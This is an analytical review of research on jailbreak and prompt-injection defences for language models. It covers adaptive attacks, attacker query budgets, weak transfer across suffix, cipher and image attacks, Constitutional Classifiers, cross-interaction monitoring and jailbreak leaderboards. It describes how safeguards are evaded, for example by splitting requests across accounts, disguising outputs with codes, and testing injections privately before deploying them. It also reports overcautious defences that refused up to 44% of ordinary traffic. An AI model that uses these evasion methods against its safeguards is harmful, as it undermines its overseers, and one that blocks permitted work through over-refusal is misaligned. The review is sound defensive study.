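Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also trained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Attack success fell to zero on both types of agent, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser-use agent and to 38.9% for the computer-use agent. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. They compared the retrained and original detectors on the fixed pages, and report no new attack adapted to the retrained one.

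The benchmark has other limits. DeAction ran with a different guard model from the original. Typing anything into the fake sign-in form counted as a successful attack, even if it was not a password. Attacks were also limited to ten rounds, and an attacker with more rounds might do better.

### Attackers with budgets

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the way that encryption is, since breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has.

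One objection to adaptive testing is that real attackers pay for each query and risk losing their accounts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries because access costs money and repeated suspicious requests may attract attention. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort in computing operations and proposes future work on whether the result is worth the attacker's investment. But it tested no attacks adapted to a defence, so its figures probably overstate how robust models are.

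Small budgets do seem to limit attacks on some recent models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. The success rate was 0–1% on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds in which the attacker could adapt. Part of that increase may come from having more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not notice repeated attacks.

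Many of the attacks that broke the twelve defences needed few queries. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, and they don't count the calls to the models that wrote and rated the candidates. The median was 37 queries for MetaSecAlign and 14 for the Llama model it was built from, but almost any attacker could send 37 queries.

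Whether a ban would stop such an attacker depends on how often the provider notices an attempt. Suppose the provider has an independent 5% chance of noticing each query and closes the account the first time it does. An attacker who needs 14 queries finishes undetected 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴), while one who needs 110 does so only 0.4% of the time. A defence that makes attacks require more queries can therefore protect a monitored service even when every attack would eventually work. The benefit shrinks if the attacker opens new accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines how tracking users fails when an attacker spreads requests over accounts that the provider can't connect.

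Bans also matter less for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A jailbreaker who searches on a commercial chatbot sends every failed attempt to its provider. Someone planting an injection can practise on a private copy of a similar agent and publish only the version that works. In the web-agent benchmark, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested adapted pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B against two other models with the same defences, without further search. Agents using those two models completed the harmful action in 84% to 95% of runs on average.

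Finding an attack also takes a different amount of compute from using it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for comparing attacks, records the two amounts separately, because GCG uses most of its compute on the search while other methods use most of theirs to sample many responses. An attacker who finds a universal perturbation needs to search only once and can reuse it in every later request.

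None of this supports the original near-zero claims, which described fixed attacks, not attackers with limited resources. A developer who wants to claim that breaking a defence takes too much effort would have to measure that effort with an attack designed for the defence. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) measures effort for undefended models by reporting success by number of attempts. Ten attempts per request were enough for a 100% success rate on Qwen3-8B and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B, and more resistant models took more attempts.

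## Why does protection against one form of attack carry over so poorly to another?

An attacker who can't get one form of attack past a defence can switch to another. A defence that stops optimised suffixes but does little about ciphers or images is therefore easy to get around. A test that averages results over several forms of attack can hide this weakness.

### Averages and the attacker's choice

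Suppose a developer adds a defence to a model that refuses to give recipes, and measures attack success before and after.

| Form of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 60% | 2% |
| Cipher | 40% | 38% |
| Image | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 30% |

The average success rate falls by 20 points, but an attacker who is free to choose will switch from a suffix, which succeeded 60% of the time before the defence, to an image, which succeeds 50% of the time. The defence therefore lowers this attacker's success rate by only 10 points.

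An attacker could also try all three forms on each request. If the forms fail independently, at least one succeeds 70% of the time (1 − 0.98 × 0.62 × 0.50), compared with 88% before the defence.

The average also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. If eight of every ten test prompts used suffixes, one used a cipher and one used an image, the same defence would lower the average from 57% to 10%.

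Real guardrails can be just as uneven. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested two of Meta's guardrails on prompts from a collection of about 105,000. The table gives the share of prompts each one flagged.

| Type of prompt | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 37.3% | 27.4% |
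| Attempts to extract a secret password | 100% | 15.2% |
| Mixed attack datasets | 54.5% | 38.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard did best on the harmful requests it was built to recognise, but missed most other attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* cites a larger comparison, Panda-Guard, which tested 19 attacks against nine defences and found that no defence was best in every case.

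There are three possible explanations, each with a different pattern of failure. A defence may have learned a surface feature of one attack, in which case it should fail when an attack lacks that feature, even if the request and the channel stay the same. It may protect only one channel, and so should fail when the same content arrives through another. Or its training may have covered too narrow a range of inputs. Protection should then fade as attacks become less like the training examples, and more varied training should help.

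### Surface features of optimised suffixes

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after seeing the tokens before it, the perplexity of n tokens is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A request whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Suppose an attacker adds a meaningless suffix of the same length, whose tokens each have a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 316, so a filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 100 would block this prompt but let the plain request through.

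SmoothLLM, a defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, relies on optimised suffixes being fragile. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Suppose a suffix has 80 characters and stops working if five or more change. If each character has an independent 10% chance of changing, the suffix still works in about 9% of copies. With three copies, it works in at least two only about 2% of the time. A fluent request is much less fragile, because a model can usually still read a sentence with a tenth of its letters wrong.

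*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) tested both defences on prompts from GCG and from PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get it past another. PAIR's prompts are fluent text, and their success rate fell far less than that of GCG's prompts under both defences, even though the test was static. This fits the surface-feature explanation, since both methods use typed text and pursue the same kind of harmful request. The adaptive search against the twelve defences exploited the same weakness by finding injections that read like office notes.

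### Surface features of datasets

A detector trained on examples can also learn features that its developer did not intend. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifiers scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%.

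Eleven of the datasets each contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

Fomin also identified 14 features among one classifier's 50 most influential whose usefulness depended on particular datasets being in the training data. But removing them changed the overall result by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

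Another test excluded whole categories of attack from training. The table compares accuracy when only the tested dataset was excluded with accuracy when its entire category was excluded.

| Category tested | Only the dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
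| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and injections, leaving the rest of the category out of training made almost no difference. Other jailbreak datasets had barely helped the classifier with a new one, so protection already carried over poorly within that category. Related training data helped substantially only with harmful requests. Even then, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests after training that included HarmBench, but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests after training that included AdvBench.

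The result also depends on which model supplies the activations. A classifier trained without the InjecAgent dataset, which hides injections in tool output, detected 98.9% of that dataset's attacks with activations from Llama 3.1 8B and none with activations from Qwen 3.5 2B. Fomin acknowledges that all these tests were static.

### Defences that guard one channel

The channel explanation is true by design for guardrails that read only typed text. A model's trained refusals depend less on the channel when the harmful content is words than when it is a picture. The ten models Li and colleagues tested refused harmful text only about five percentage points less often when it appeared in an image.

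Pictures of harmful subjects trigger refusal more weakly than harmful words in an image do. Li and colleagues found this when the typed request was neutral and, for eight of the ten models, also when it was an unrelated, harmless question.

Li and colleagues also found that five directions in a model's activations could capture safety in text, but at least 50 were needed for pictures. Safety training on text may therefore leave much of what matters for safety in pictures unchanged.

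Researchers can deliberately transfer some of this protection. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that adding internal signals taken from two models' refusals of harmful text made the models more inclined to refuse risky combinations of image and text that they had previously failed to refuse.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that applying refusal directions computed from text made models refuse more unsafe images. Stronger versions of this intervention also made Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refuse more safe images. These models seem to have a refusal mechanism that works for images, but images often fail to trigger it.

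Protection carries over more easily between attacks that use the same channel. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defence based on the internal shift that image jailbreaks cause. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, measuring the shift on either of two image datasets also gave protection on datasets not used for the measurement.

Developers harden a model against prompt injection by training it to ignore instructions in material it reads for the user, but an agent may also receive instructions from other agents it has to talk to. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studied an adversary that has no tools of its own and tries, through conversation alone, to get a tool-using agent to misuse its tools. The material the agent read contained no injections.

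Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller relative of the hardened model described earlier, carried out the forbidden action in 39.2% of these attacks, even though the researchers had trained their attacker against a different model. This figure alone doesn't show whether the hardening gave partial protection, but resistance to injected text still left a large gap in protection in a closely related situation.

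### Training that covers too small a region

The best way to test whether a defense carries over to other attacks is to change as little as possible about the attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), researchers trained models of different sizes to resist GCG suffixes, then moved the adversarial text elsewhere in the prompt. Large models kept most of their resistance when the text was in the middle, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model kept much resistance when the text was at the beginning.

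The attacks all used the same channel and the same kind of meaningless text, so a change of channel or a lack of odd wording can't explain the failure. The models might have learned position as a surface feature, but that wouldn't easily explain why the large models coped with text in the middle. Both results fit the explanation that protection weakens as attacks differ more from the training examples.

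If coverage matters, a defence should transfer well between similar attacks, and some defences do. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector called AdvGuard on four families of attack that all try to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Each test used a family left out of the detector's training. AdvGuard caught every attack from three of the families and 99.9% from PLeak, with no false alarms.

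*BASIS* (2026) reports a similar result for six types of prompt injection against Qwen3-8B. Detectors trained on only one type ranked every attack of the other five types above every clean prompt, but they were less confident than a detector trained on all six. Their average log-loss was typically 0.15–0.27, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 76–86%. Training on all six types reduced the loss to 0.03–0.04, or about 96–97%.

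Fomin's results are a reason to be cautious about AdvGuard's near-perfect score. Its developers left each attack family out of training in turn, but they divided one pool of harmless prompts between training and testing. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising that pool and treating everything else as an attack. To rule this out, they would also have to test AdvGuard on harmless prompts from a new source.

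In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence that protection can carry over more widely. Their defence learns to strengthen or weaken some of a language model's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, without changing the model's weights. They trained it on equal numbers of plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, then tested it on 2,115 new prompts from nine types of attack, six of them absent from training. The table gives the results with 60 harmful and 60 harmless training prompts.

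| Model | Attacks rejected without the defence | Attacks rejected with it | Harmless prompts accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 87.5% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek | 61.7% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 43.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Vicuna | 77.8% | 100% | 93.6% |

The high acceptance rate for harmless prompts matters because a model can reject unfamiliar attacks by refusing nearly everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data made OpenChat reject 99.6% of attacks, but it then accepted only 10.8% of harmless prompts. AttentionSwitch avoided this excessive refusal, so much of its protection seems to carry over to new types of text attack.

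These rejection rates are averages over nine types of attack, three of which were used to train the defence. On OpenChat, about 56 of the 2,115 attacks succeeded. If each type had 235 prompts and all the successes came from one type, that type would succeed 24% of the time. The test also used text-only models and a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show how the defence would handle images or an attacker who adapts.

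The choice of training attacks matters as well as their number. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence that learns the basic steps that make up jailbreaks. Training on steps from two methods, ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, protected well against unseen jailbreaks, while steps from PAIR and FlipAttack gave more limited protection. The study attributes the better results to an underlying similarity between the training attacks and the new ones.

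Gaps in training data probably account for part of the other two explanations. A detector is more likely to rely on a surface feature if every attack in its training data has that feature, and a channel missing from training is a very large gap. More varied training could help in both cases, but it would not help a perplexity filter, which measures only how improbable a text is, or a text guardrail that never receives the image.

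### Transfer between models and between similar defences

Some defences do transfer from one model to another. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how similarly 82 models from 24 providers answered the same prompts. Their defence places one example of an attack and a refusal before each request. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models, then tried those examples on other models.

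A defence taken from another model worked better when the two models behaved similarly. On 30 target models, a defence from the most similar model lowered attack success by an average of 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from another model by the same provider. Those figures come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the difference was much smaller, with reductions of 22.1 and 21.2 points.

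The study tested transfer between models while keeping the form of attack the same. All the attacks were typed prompts from one collection, whose 11 harmful categories sort requests by topic rather than by how an attacker disguises them. The study therefore can't show whether an example that helps against these prompts would also help against attacks that use a cipher or an image.

The protection that transferred may also have been mostly a general tendency to refuse. When the models used their own best defences, their compliance with harmless requests fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by the refusal-phrase judge. On attacks that Helm and colleagues had not used to choose the defence, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones.

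Similar defences can also share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image before it reaches a classifier. They optimised pixel changes of at most 4/255 against one purifier, then used the same images against others without access to those systems. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers that filter, compress or partly regenerate an image.

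All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, which may have made transfer easier, but this can't be the whole explanation because attacks made through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. Keeping a purifier secret, or switching randomly between several, may therefore add little protection if an attacker can practise on a similar public one.

Here too, the attacks all took the same form, a small change to an image's pixels. The attacks transferred from one defence to another with the same purpose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not study transfer between different families of defence, such as from purifiers to classifiers trained on adversarial images. Their result gives a developer reason to expect similar defences to fail together, but it doesn't show how any of them would handle a cipher or a typographic attack.

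## Which defences hold up better, and at what cost?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine varied training data with several layers of protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an input guardrail and an output guardrail. These are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning here single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one field. The first field covered was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

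### Training data from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and restricted content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals.

To turn these rules into training data, the developers have a language model without refusal training write questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then vary this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques. The developers also add ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data.

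The input classifier scores the prompt, and its training also covers attempts to agree on a code with the model or to make the answer unreadable to anyone without the prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops at the first score above the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and the first three scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.85, the answer stops at the third token.

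### What the attackers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for each report. The attackers knew how the system was built. They had to find one jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

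None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report contained more than five, and no attacker had more than six across all their reports.

An attacker who needs many correct answers in a row gains little from partial success. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being fully detailed, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real questions vary in difficulty and attackers can retry, so this is only an illustration.

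The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some attackers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points through volume. Sharma and colleagues think the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers were.

The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

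The later system blocked 95% of automated attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. But this was a static test. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, so those attacks don't show how well the later system would have resisted them.

### Judging the answer together with the question

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways to evade classifiers that check inputs and outputs separately. An attacker can scatter a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer. Two attacks that did both lowered the model's accuracy on science questions by 56% and 34%, a loss known as the jailbreak tax, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

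Suppose a model refuses to give recipes, and a user asks for one in which "gravel" stands for rice. The answer tells the user to rinse the gravel and cover it with water. Someone who asked how to clean gravel for an aquarium could get the same sentence. An output classifier receives only that sentence, so it must give both answers the same score. It either misses the recipe or blocks the aquarium advice, however well its developers trained it.

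Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the conversation as each batch of new tokens arrives. In the example, it has the instruction about gravel as well as the answer, so it can give the recipe a high score and the aquarium advice a low one.

The change also helps with scattered requests. A classifier that has only the prompt would need to put the pieces together itself, but the model often does this at the start of its answer, and the exchange classifier can use that text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled pieces often resemble the ciphers their classifiers already learn to block.

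### Screening cheaply before checking carefully

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced, so they put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each alarm leads only to a second check.

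If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about a third of a unit. About 10% of exchanges go on to the second check, so the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Together with newer, more efficient models, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.

Most of the remaining compute went to the first check, which an activation probe can do with very little extra computation. The probe takes the activations that the protected model already computes as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. With 46 layers of 4,096 values each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

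Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to how they train probes. First, they average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.4, which is below zero and so still counts as harmless.

The second change is needed because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those highly too. Cunningham and colleagues weight each position's error by the exponential of its score. In an exchange with two positions that score 3 and −3, the first gets 99.75% of the weight and the second 0.25%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score.

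In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The average cost is then about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 units for the earlier two-stage version. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The combination outperformed either part alone on about 7,000 recorded attacks. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, so the larger classifier and the probe probably fail on different inputs more often than the two classifiers do.

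### How much the successor improved

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. All the figures come from Anthropic, although many of the attackers were outsiders.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
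| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of the exchange classifier, and about 1/29 of the compute of Anthropic's earlier separate classifiers.

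The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, which the system scored without blocking anything. This is much lower than the earlier 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, but the newer version of the separate classifiers had already reduced the rate to 0.073%. The 0.05% includes correct refusals and is an average over all users. Scientists may have a higher refusal rate, because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did.

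In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, at either full or half detail. The evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors is weaker, because it rests on few successful attacks. If the final system and the separate classifiers were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in the Claude models protected, the questions and the payments.

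The two-stage version gives reason to be cautious about results from paid volunteers. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Watching patterns across interactions

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated search that succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Because an automated search produces a series of blocked requests, the institute recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

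Such monitoring could also help when each request is acceptable on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test by the contractor Trajectory Labs. In ten sessions, its testers split hacking tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational. Four sessions produced a working exploit, always with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have produced similar results unaided. A monitor could link the requests made to Fable 5.1, but not those made to another company's model.

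Blocking more of these requests one by one would make models less useful. After a dispute in June 2026 over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Willison (2026) quoted the argument that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests. On this view, a model that refused them would be worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a provider investigates every account with at least five flags in 1,000 requests, and flags on harmless requests are independent. If 0.05% of harmless requests are flagged, an ordinary user averages 0.5 flags per 1,000 requests and has about a 0.017% chance of reaching five. Among 10 million such users, the provider would wrongly investigate about 1,700. If there were also 100 attackers and the monitor caught them all, only about one in 18 investigated accounts would belong to an attacker.

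Users with a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous subjects would get the most false alarms. A biologist whose harmless requests are flagged 1% of the time can expect ten flags in 1,000 requests and has a 97% chance of reaching five. A provider could raise the threshold for such users, but it would first have to verify who they are, and attackers might try to pose as scientists.

Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep records and link them to a person or account. The provider could store only the scores and delete the conversations, but then an investigator would have little evidence to tell a biologist from an attacker. Linking several accounts to one person takes more data, such as payment details or network addresses. UK AISI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitoring it recommends, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

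### Independent tests of current models

The broadest recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and combined them into 1,000 random variants and 500 chosen by an expert. They tested four companies' models on 360 requests about CBRN weapons, explosives and hacking. The team counted a variant as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains.

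| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be chance. The zeros are less certain. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. With those error rates, a variant that really worked on 95% of requests would have a measured success rate of

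0.764 × 0.95 + 0.023 × 0.05 = 73%,

just below the 75% threshold. The judge's errors may not be spread evenly, but some attacks that work on most requests could have gone uncounted.

The test was also static, because running an adaptive search for each model and request would have cost too much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the result as a floor and not a certificate of safety. Of the 67 components, 17 transform text or turn it into other media, for example by encoding it or rendering it as a typographic image. Each variant used at most one of these 17, and the headline counts don't separate them from other techniques.

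Protection also varies by subject within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of UK AISI's red team said that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had invested in protecting against a few severe kinds of misuse, so results for CBRN weapons are little evidence of how well a model resists other misuse.

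Different definitions of success make these results hard to compare with Anthropic's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale that gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

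### What developers report

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests against adaptive attackers. In Anthropic's own test, the attacker was a language model that could call the protected model 400 times, see which calls were blocked and return to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. The result for harmful questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

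All these tests concerned hacking, and Anthropic arranged for the outside testers to take part. The results are grouped by tester and task, not by whether a request was typed, encoded or written in an image. The most detailed evidence on how Anthropic's classifiers handle encodings is still the test by Zhu and colleagues, in which most jailbreaks failed but a few complex ciphers often got through.

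The card also shows that a system prompt, which is easy to add, can greatly reduce harmful answers. Without Anthropic's classifiers, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of plainly harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and to 0.47% with Anthropic's Claude.ai prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, but this was not a test of jailbreaks. Developers who use the model through its API also supply their own system prompt.

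Anthropic breaks down its prompt injection results by the environment where the attack arrives. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment. In a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 57.1% of the time. By July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In a separate Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The graphical-interface and browser tests used different scenarios, so the fall from 57.1% to zero does not measure how much the models improved.
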